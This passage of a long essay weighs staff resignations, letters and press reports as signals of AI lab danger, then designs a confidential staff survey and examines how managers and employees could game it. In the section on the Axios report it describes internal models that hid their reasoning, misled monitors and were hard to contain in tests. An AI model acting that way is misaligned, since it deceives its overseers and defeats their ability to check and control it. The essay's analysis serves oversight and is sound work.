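in a safe quarter and 1 − *e*^(−1) ≈ 63% in a dangerous one. If 1 quarter in 50 is dangerous, seeing a resignation raises the probability of danger from 2% to only about 3%. The rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

The available figures on departures count everyone who leaves, for any reason. Fortune (2026) cites the data firm Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hires for every one who leaves. At Google DeepMind, this ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. It was 3 at Meta in 2025, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving because they see danger, since a lab that halves its hiring will halve its ratio even if departures stay the same.

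Where people go is a little more informative. Of those who left DeepMind over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore went to another company building the same technology, and most of them are unlikely to have left because they thought nobody should build it. Some may have thought that Anthropic would build it more safely. According to Fortune (2025), a 2025 report by the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for caution could explain that, but so could better pay or the hope that its shares would rise faster.

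### Who is left

Departures can make a workforce look calmer. In a hypothetical safety team of 50, 40 people are seriously worried. Ten of them resign because they think the danger is too great, and only three of their ten replacements are worried. The worried share of the team falls from 80% to 66%, and a board that looked only at a poll of the team would conclude that things had improved. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. If the most worried had followed him, Anthropic's next internal measure of concern might well have been lower.

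The people who stay may also become more worried, or more willing to speak. Hubinger and Marks posted in response to Coxon. So did Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he had planned to write about the move at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to speak sooner. An outsider who treated four alarmed insiders in one week as four separate signals would be overcounting, because Coxon's resignation had prompted the other three to speak then. No study of lab staff has measured whether departures reduce or increase worry overall.

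Benton's move falls between exit and voice. He left his employer for an organisation that assesses AI companies, so his knowledge may still be useful to outsiders. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Axios notes that Google researchers have also resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably with their shares already in hand. Outsiders have less reason to think those researchers gave up much by leaving.

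### Two dozen sources

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, so a single resentful source is an unlikely explanation. That number is still tiny compared with the two workforces, which together had about 16,000 people on LinkedIn that summer, and some of the sources did not work at either company.

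A reporter could find two dozen alarmed sources whether alarm was rare or common. If only 2% of those 16,000 people were alarmed, that would be 320 people, and the reporter would need fewer than one in ten of them to talk. If half were alarmed, the reporter would find two dozen more easily, but readers would see the same article. People who think everything is fine also have little reason to contact a journalist, and their view rarely makes a story. To judge how widespread the alarm was, outsiders would need to know how many employees the reporter approached and what the calm ones said.

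The details Mills's sources gave are worth more than the number of sources, because an evaluator with access could check them. The sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it, and that were hard to contain in tests. Unlike the July letter, the report came before any known harm from releasing these models. But if the companies hold the models back, nobody will find out whether releasing them would have been dangerous.

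The companies' replies are informative too. In the remarks Mills quotes, neither company's spokesperson denied that the models had been hard to control, although a company that thought its staff had imagined the problem would have had good reason to say so. The OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

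### Marketing, ideology and rivalry

Sceptics can explain all this alarm without assuming that AI is dangerous. It may be marketing to investors, or it may reflect the ideology of people who feared AI before the labs hired them. Leading companies may also like an international agreement to slow down, because it could preserve their lead.

The marketing explanation fits companies better than individuals. Coxon gave up shares whose value the marketing would have raised. While his employer, Anthropic, was preparing to go public, Hubinger posted that it had no plan for its central technical problem. Candour about risk is part of Anthropic's reputation, so his post may have done less damage there than it would have done at another company, but it would still be a poor advertisement.

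Ideology is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The people who sign letters and resign are not a random sample, and some of them held these views before they saw an unreleased model. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed both the 2024 and 2026 letters, so the two letters are not wholly independent evidence. But prior belief cannot be the whole explanation, because several signatories wrote that recent progress had surprised them. People who build the models also signed the letter, not only those who study their safety, and Coxon worked on pretraining.

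Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, thought it striking that staff of such bitter competitors had agreed on anything. Their agreement does not refute the suspicion, since rivals can share an interest in keeping newcomers out. But an agreement that slowed frontier AI development would also reduce the growth that makes the signatories' shares valuable. Keeping newcomers out is probably a real motive for some executives but a poor explanation of why an engineer with no say in strategy would sign.

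### What outsiders can reasonably conclude

As evidence of danger in general, these signals should change the mind of anyone who believed that lab staff privately think the risk is hype. Some of the people who know the models best sincerely fear them, and a few have suffered for saying so. By contrast, the managers who sold mortgage securities before the housing crash bought more houses themselves, which gave no sign that they feared a crash. How much outsiders should raise their estimate of the danger depends on how reliable the insiders' judgement is, and nobody has a record of how accurate their predictions of catastrophe are.

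The letters and resignations are very weak evidence of current danger at any one company. Nearly all of them concern the race between companies. They clustered after widely reported incidents, and the largest had the employers' approval. An investor who sold Anthropic's shares and bought OpenAI's because of Coxon's post would have misread it. A regulator would learn more from the resignation of someone who had worked on a particular system, named a fault in it and left before any public incident. Several resignations from one team within a month, also before any public incident, would justify an inspection even if nobody gave a reason for leaving.

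Outsiders can also learn about risks inside a lab from independent evaluators, without waiting for an employee to quit. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access to the company, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, without publishing details that attackers could use. METR could then investigate questions that a departing employee can only raise in a resignation post, such as how much of Anthropic's safety record is luck.

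## How a survey of staff concern could be built and gamed

An outside team with employee-like access to a lab, such as METR's at Anthropic, could survey the staff as well as study the models. The labs' own safety plans include little about surveying staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits only xAI's framework with mentioning employee surveys, and those were to ask staff what advances in AI they expected, such as benchmark results. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June lists "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of an imminent threat, but that depends on an employee deciding to come forward.

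In a hypothetical lab where 600 people train, test, secure or run the models, most choices that make a survey of those people more informative would also make it easier to work out who said what.

### Who runs it and who answers

An outside organisation should run the survey, under a contract that stops the company from dropping questions or blocking publication. Employees may tell a university or an independent evaluator things they would not tell their human resources department. The company would still have to supply a full staff list so that the organisation can calculate the response rate and notice if it falls.

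The survey should be confidential rather than anonymous, so that the organisation can track the same people from one quarter to the next and follow up with someone who has described a fault. Some staff will be less frank as a result, so the organisation could also offer a fully anonymous form, as long as it counts those replies separately.

The organisation should invite all 600, plus any contractors who do the same work, because a small random sample could easily miss the two or three people who know about a fault. It should also ask people who work near a project, not only the project's own team. In Google's prediction markets, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that members of a project and their friends tended to bet that it would go well. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more profitable trades.

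If the organisation divides the 600 at random into three groups and asks one group each month, nobody answers more than four times a year but there is a new reading every month. When six people know about a fault, the chance that next month's group includes at least one of them is

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91%.

The figure is 33% when only one person knows, so the lab still needs a channel that staff can use on any day. It also needs a very short extra survey of testers before each big release, since a company may decide on an update like the one to GPT-4o in less than a month.

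### What to ask

| Question | Form of answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In the past three months, have you seen a safeguard switched off, skipped or bypassed? | Yes or no, then what, where and when | Faults that someone can check |
| In the past three months, has anyone overruled a safety recommendation that you know of? | Yes or no, then details | Bad decisions |
| How uneasy are you about the project you know best? | 0 to 4 | Hunches that nobody can yet explain |
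| How likely is the company to have a serious incident, as the EU code defines it, in the next 90 days? | A percentage | Forecasts with a known outcome |
| If you found a serious fault tomorrow, would you report it, and would anyone act? | Two five-point scales | Fear and futility |
| In the past three months, have you kept a safety concern to yourself? | Yes or no, with some forced answers | Silence |

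Even people who are not worried can provide evidence by answering the questions about safeguards and overruled recommendations. The unease rating copies the scale Mayo Clinic nurses used for patients. It covers one project because a rating of the whole company would mix too many different fears.

The organisation can score forecasts that name a defined event and a date. A common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 10% scores 0.01 if there is no incident and 0.81 if there is one. Serious incidents are too rare to show within a few years who forecasts well, so the survey should include more common events, such as whether the security team will stop a test in the next 90 days. Respondents should type a number because a single option for everything below 50%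 hides too much, as METR pointed out about Anthropic's form.

Survey questions about silence need a time limit. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. The poll combined three kinds of concern and set no time period, so repeating it next quarter would hardly show whether workers had become quieter about safety.

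The survey's wording should stay the same for years. When the organisation has to change a question, it can give half the respondents the old version and half the new one for a few months to see how much of any jump in the results comes from the wording.

### Anonymity in small teams

A warning from a small group disappears in a company-wide average, so the organisation has to split the results by role, such as training, evaluation, security, infrastructure and deployment. But the smaller the group, the easier it is to guess who said what. If one member of a four-person team reports a skipped test, their manager may quickly work out who it was.

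A common remedy is to withhold results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten, but readers can often work them out by subtraction. Suppose 12 of a division's 40 people report a skipped test. The company sees the results for two of the division's three teams, 5 of 18 and 4 of 17, but not for the third, which has only five members. Three of those five must have said yes. A minimum size also doesn't protect a unanimous group, because if all ten members say yes, everyone knows each person's answer.

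The organisation should choose a few broad groups in advance for reporting results, and never publish results for overlapping groups. It can still examine smaller teams' results itself. Written answers are harder to disguise, since colleagues may recognise a phrase or remember who was on shift. The organisation should paraphrase them and ask the author's permission before passing on any detail that only a few people could know. Some authors will refuse, leaving the organisation aware of a fault that it cannot fully describe to the board.

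### Forced answers

Employees may also answer more freely if nobody can tell whether a given answer is their real one. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed adding random noise to survey answers for this purpose. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the idea.

In the forced-response version, each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers yes and anyone who rolls a 6 answers no, whatever the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the true share of people who would say yes, the share who actually say it is (2/3)π + 1/6. So if 30% of 200 people say yes, the estimate is

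π = (0.30 − 1/6) / (2/3) = 20%.

Only about 56% of the people who said yes in this example meant it, so a manager who saw one person's yes could not be sure of anything. The protection costs precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) / (2/3) ≈ 4.9 percentage points,

compared with √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 2.8 points for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The lab would need about three times as many respondents to get the same precision. To be reasonably confident that silence had grown between two groups of 200, it would need to see a rise of about 14 points.

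With 16 respondents the standard error is about 17 points, so an estimate of 20% is consistent with a true figure anywhere from zero to half the team. If those 16 are the whole team, there is no sampling error, but the forced answers still leave an error of about 14 points. The method is therefore least informative in small teams, whose members most need the protection.

Direct questions can be so misleading that the noise of indirect ones is worth accepting. In Mississippi in 2011, a direct survey question understated the vote against an anti-abortion amendment by more than 20 percentage points, according to a presentation by Zhou (2019). A standard error of 5 points is worth accepting to remove a bias of 20 points, but not to remove a bias of 2.

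A nervous employee who rolls a 1 may still answer no. If everyone did this in the example, only 13% would say yes and the formula would give an impossible estimate of −5%. Every yes would also be sincere, so answering yes would reveal an employee's concern. For these reasons, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, argue that dice are unsuitable for surveys that a company repeats. They had the survey system record a random share of answers as yes, so the protection didn't depend on respondents following instructions.

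A phone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer tested whether people report more harassment when some answers are automatically recorded as yes. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment by their supervisor, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. With the automatic yeses, and after correcting for them, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45%. Omitting the name of the worker's team made no significant difference. If engineers behaved the same way, a lab could record people's roles without losing much candour, but an engineer on a six-person project may well feel more exposed than a worker in a large factory.

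Forced answers work only for questions with fixed options, because nobody can randomise a description of a fault. They also limit what the lab can do with an answer, since it can't fairly discipline a manager over a yes that a computer may have generated. They suit the question about keeping a concern to oneself, where the lab wants to know how common silence is without needing to know who was silent.

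### What reading triggers what inquiry

The board's safety committee and an outside evaluator or regulator should receive the results on the same day, so that executives cannot quietly shelve them. Managers should see results only for the broad groups. Staff should get a summary and an account of what the company did about the previous results, because people who see no action may stop answering. The board should decide before the first survey which results will trigger action.

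| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| One person describes a disabled safeguard or a skipped test | Someone outside the team checks within two working days |
| Two people independently describe the same bad habit, or unease jumps in one role group | Outside inspection of that area |
| Fewer people in a group reply, or more say they would keep quiet | Confidential interviews about the group's managers, and no trust in its other good results |
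| Unease rises everywhere after alarming news | The same questions again a month later |
| An inspection confirms a serious fault | The board decides whether to halt the work |

A single report should be enough to start a check. In the Bangladeshi survey, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that among teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment, only 8% had a second. A rule that required two complaints would have missed most cases. At a lab, too, only one engineer may have read a particular log.

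The alarm threshold for numerical readings has to account for how many readings there are. Five role groups, four numerical questions and 12 months produce 240 readings a year. If each had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm when nothing had changed, the lab would have about 12 false alarms a year. Requiring a rise of three standard errors would cut that to about one every three years. But each monthly reading for a role group would cover only about 40 people, so if 20% of them normally answer yes to a direct question, that share would have to rise by about 19 percentage points to set off an alarm. Checks that take little work can have a lower threshold, while inspections that take a lot of work probably need one close to three standard errors.

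### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) worked with Coventry University to build a survey of AI lab staff, which the university's ethics board approved. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core section takes about five minutes and an optional extension about ten. The questions cover awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels people can use. The survey should therefore reveal more about what keeps staff from speaking up than about how dangerous any company is.

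AIWI does not track IP addresses or use cookies, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. It advises respondents to use a personal device and a private network, which is sensible given that OpenAI's security team has searched internal messages and documents to trace leaks. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

Such strong anonymity makes it hard to keep impostors out. AIWI recruits in ways that give it some idea of who is answering, and it checks for contradictory answers. It also asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, which would probably stop outsiders but not a former employee with a grudge. AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, yet it promises "no metadata collection". It may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but a nervous engineer might not trust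 that.

AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies, so staff have nothing to gain by lying to make their employer look better or worse. But without comparisons, a regulator could not use the survey to decide which lab to inspect, especially when respondents don't name their employer.

In a separate campaign, AIWI rates AI companies on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems, and a Coventry academic is among its partners. The ratings assess policies rather than survey answers, but employees who have heard of them may doubt the survey's promise not to rank companies. AIWI's founder, Koch, is also a public critic of the labs, and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents OpenAI's dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Staff who agree are probably more likely to fill in the survey.

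AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published any results as of early December 2026. The results will not show what share of a lab's staff is worried, because people choose whether to take part and nobody knows how many saw the invitation. They could still show which barriers respondents mention most and which questions frightened people leave blank.

### How managers could game it

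Managers can reduce the concern that a survey records without reducing the danger. They can remind the team of the company's many safeguards the day before it answers, or suggest that a bad result will delay everyone's launch. They can pick cheerful respondents if they control the selection. They can also punish a group for poor results, even just with extra paperwork, which gives its members a reason to report less concern next time. Having an outsider select the respondents prevents hand-picking. Asking respondents whether anyone suggested how to answer would expose some of the coaching, and the organisation can also put the same questions to people who have recently left.

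Restricting information is harder to detect. If a manager limits the results of a worrying test to three people, the rest of the team stays calm and answers the survey accordingly. There may be good security reasons for the restriction, but fewer people could then notice a mistake, so the danger might rise while the survey results improved.

These tricks illustrate Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Before anyone acts on the survey, low concern may be a fair sign that a team is safe, because the main way to have calm engineers is to have few faults. If the company then ties managers' bonuses to low concern, managers can earn the bonus by fixing faults, which is slow and expensive, or by influencing the answers, which is quick. The more they influence the answers, the less reliable low concern becomes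 as a sign of safety.

### How staff could game it

Some employees want the work to stop and might answer a survey as if they were voting on it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside frontier companies. In the Movchan poll, 72% of respondents said they would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. Most of them would presumably still answer a factual question honestly, but a few who didn't could distort an average. If 190 people put the chance of a serious incident at 2% and ten activists put it at 100%, the average is 6.9%. The median stays at 2%, but it would also stay there if those ten were the only ones who knew about a real fault.

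The organisation can use the median answer for its forecast and ask the people who gave extreme answers what they have seen. Someone who knows of a real fault can point to it, and a colleague can check for any fault that someone invents to support an exaggerated answer.

Other employees have reason to understate their concern. Mousicos reports that in the Movchan poll, 42% of workers cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry as a reason for staying silent, and 40% cited fear of losing equity. An engineer who expects to sell shares next month may worry that a bad survey result will leak. Understatement and exaggeration are unlikely to cancel out, because they would probably peak at different times. Understatement should be strongest just before a share sale, and exaggeration just before the company decides on a big training run. Reported concern could then rise and fall with the company's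 calendar while the danger stayed the same.

Gaming could ruin even a good instrument. In the earlier worked example, with danger in 1 quarter in 50, an alarm meant a 14% chance of danger. Suppose that coaching halves that poll's hit rate to 40% and that activists triple its false alarm rate to 30%. An alarm now means

(0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 2.6%,

barely above the 2% that the board could have assumed without a survey.

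The best defence against gaming is probably to keep the stakes low. If a high concern score leads only to an inspection, a manager with nothing to hide has less reason to fight it, and an activist gains little by inflating the score. The company should never pay managers for low scores. It could instead judge them on how quickly they resolve the faults their staff describe, though this might tempt them to close cases too early.

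### Prediction markets

A company could let employees bet instead of asking them questions. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the lab has a serious incident by the end of March. A price of 5 cents then implies a probability of about 5%. Bets reward people for being right, and anyone who thinks activists have pushed the price too high can profit by betting against them. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google, whose prediction markets from 2005 to 2007 are among the best studied, had started a new internal one by the end of 2021.

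The 25% improvement over company experts that Cowgill and Zitzewitz found comes from forecasts of car sales at Ford. That result is uncertain, because a gap that large would appear about 10% of the time even if the market and the expert were equally good. The markets also mostly covered sales, deadlines and economic figures, so they provide little evidence about how well markets predict rare disasters. At Google, outcomes that traders priced below 20% happened slightly more often than the prices implied.

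Optimism is the more serious problem. In an earlier version of their paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that Google's traders overpriced the on-time completion of projects by about 24 percentage points, after allowing for their other biases. The traders showed no significant optimism about product quality or demand. So the bias was strongest for outcomes that employees controlled, perhaps because some wanted to impress their managers. Employees also have some control over whether their own project is safe, so a safety market might well be too optimistic. Mood matters as well. When Google's shares rose by 2%, the prices of good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 points, but the effect soon faded. Such swings would affect a survey that stays open for two weeks less than one that closes in a day.

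Managers' reactions to these markets varied. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a certain senior executive, and its traders bet heavily that it would fail again. An executive joked to the whole company about the "lack of brown-nosing", changed the plan, and the company made the hire that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted markets that had forecast problems with projects, one of which became a well-known debacle. A lab's executives might do the same to a survey if they had the power.

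An employee who can bet on disasters could profit by causing an incident or by failing to prevent one. Google's prizes came to only about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, which would limit that temptation but also gives people little reason to research a rare event. At a listed company, a betting price that revealed serious trouble could also be inside information. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price.

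A lab could use a prediction market for narrower questions, such as whether the safety tests will be finished before the launch date. Google's employees bet on similar questions and tended to be too optimistic about deadlines, so a low price for "yes" would be a strong warning that the lab was about to cut the tests short.

### Finding out whether it works

After each survey, and before it learns the outcome, the organisation should give a third party a dated list of the areas it considers most at risk, along with the rule that produced the list. It could not then claim to have foreseen an incident it had not predicted. People who have not seen the survey should decide what goes into the incident log and how serious each entry is, just as the reviewers of the Mayo nurses' alarms did not know the scores.

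Comparing alarms with the log can make the alarms look more accurate than they are, because an inspection after an alarm will find faults that nobody would have found in an area without one. The lab can correct for this by also inspecting some areas without alarms, chosen at random, and not telling the inspectors which areas had alarms. Suppose that each year it inspects six areas with an alarm and six without, and finds serious faults in four of the areas with alarms and one of the areas without. If alarms were unrelated to faults, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 12% of the time. After a second year with the same results, the figure for both years combined would be about 2%, which would give the lab some evidence that the alarms are useful.

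The lab could also plant harmless faults, such as a switched-off dummy monitor, and check whether staff report them in the survey. If staff reported 12 of 20, the estimated hit rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. This measures only how well people report faults they can see, and those who hear about the exercise might be more watchful for a while.

Leaks to the press provide another check on a survey. AIWI has identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. A lab that had been running a survey at the time could look back to see whether anyone had mentioned the same problem there first. If a concern reached a reporter but not the survey, that would suggest staff did not trust the survey. This check would miss concerns that reached neither.

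It would be much harder to show that the survey makes a lab safer. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which of Google's goals got a prediction market and see whether those goals fared better, but they calculated that Google had too few goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect. The CONCERN trial could compare death rates across 74 hospital units, and no lab has anything similar.

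Finally, the organisation should publish every reading on a fixed date, including unremarkable ones, with a delay if the details are sensitive. Otherwise outsiders cannot calculate a false alarm rate, and a company could release only flattering results. Even a complete record would mostly show whether the survey predicts small faults, such as skipped tests and disabled monitors. A survey that predicts these may still fail to predict a catastrophe. BP's refinery at Texas City had its best injury rate while its pipes were corroding, so the injury rate gave no warning of the corrosion.
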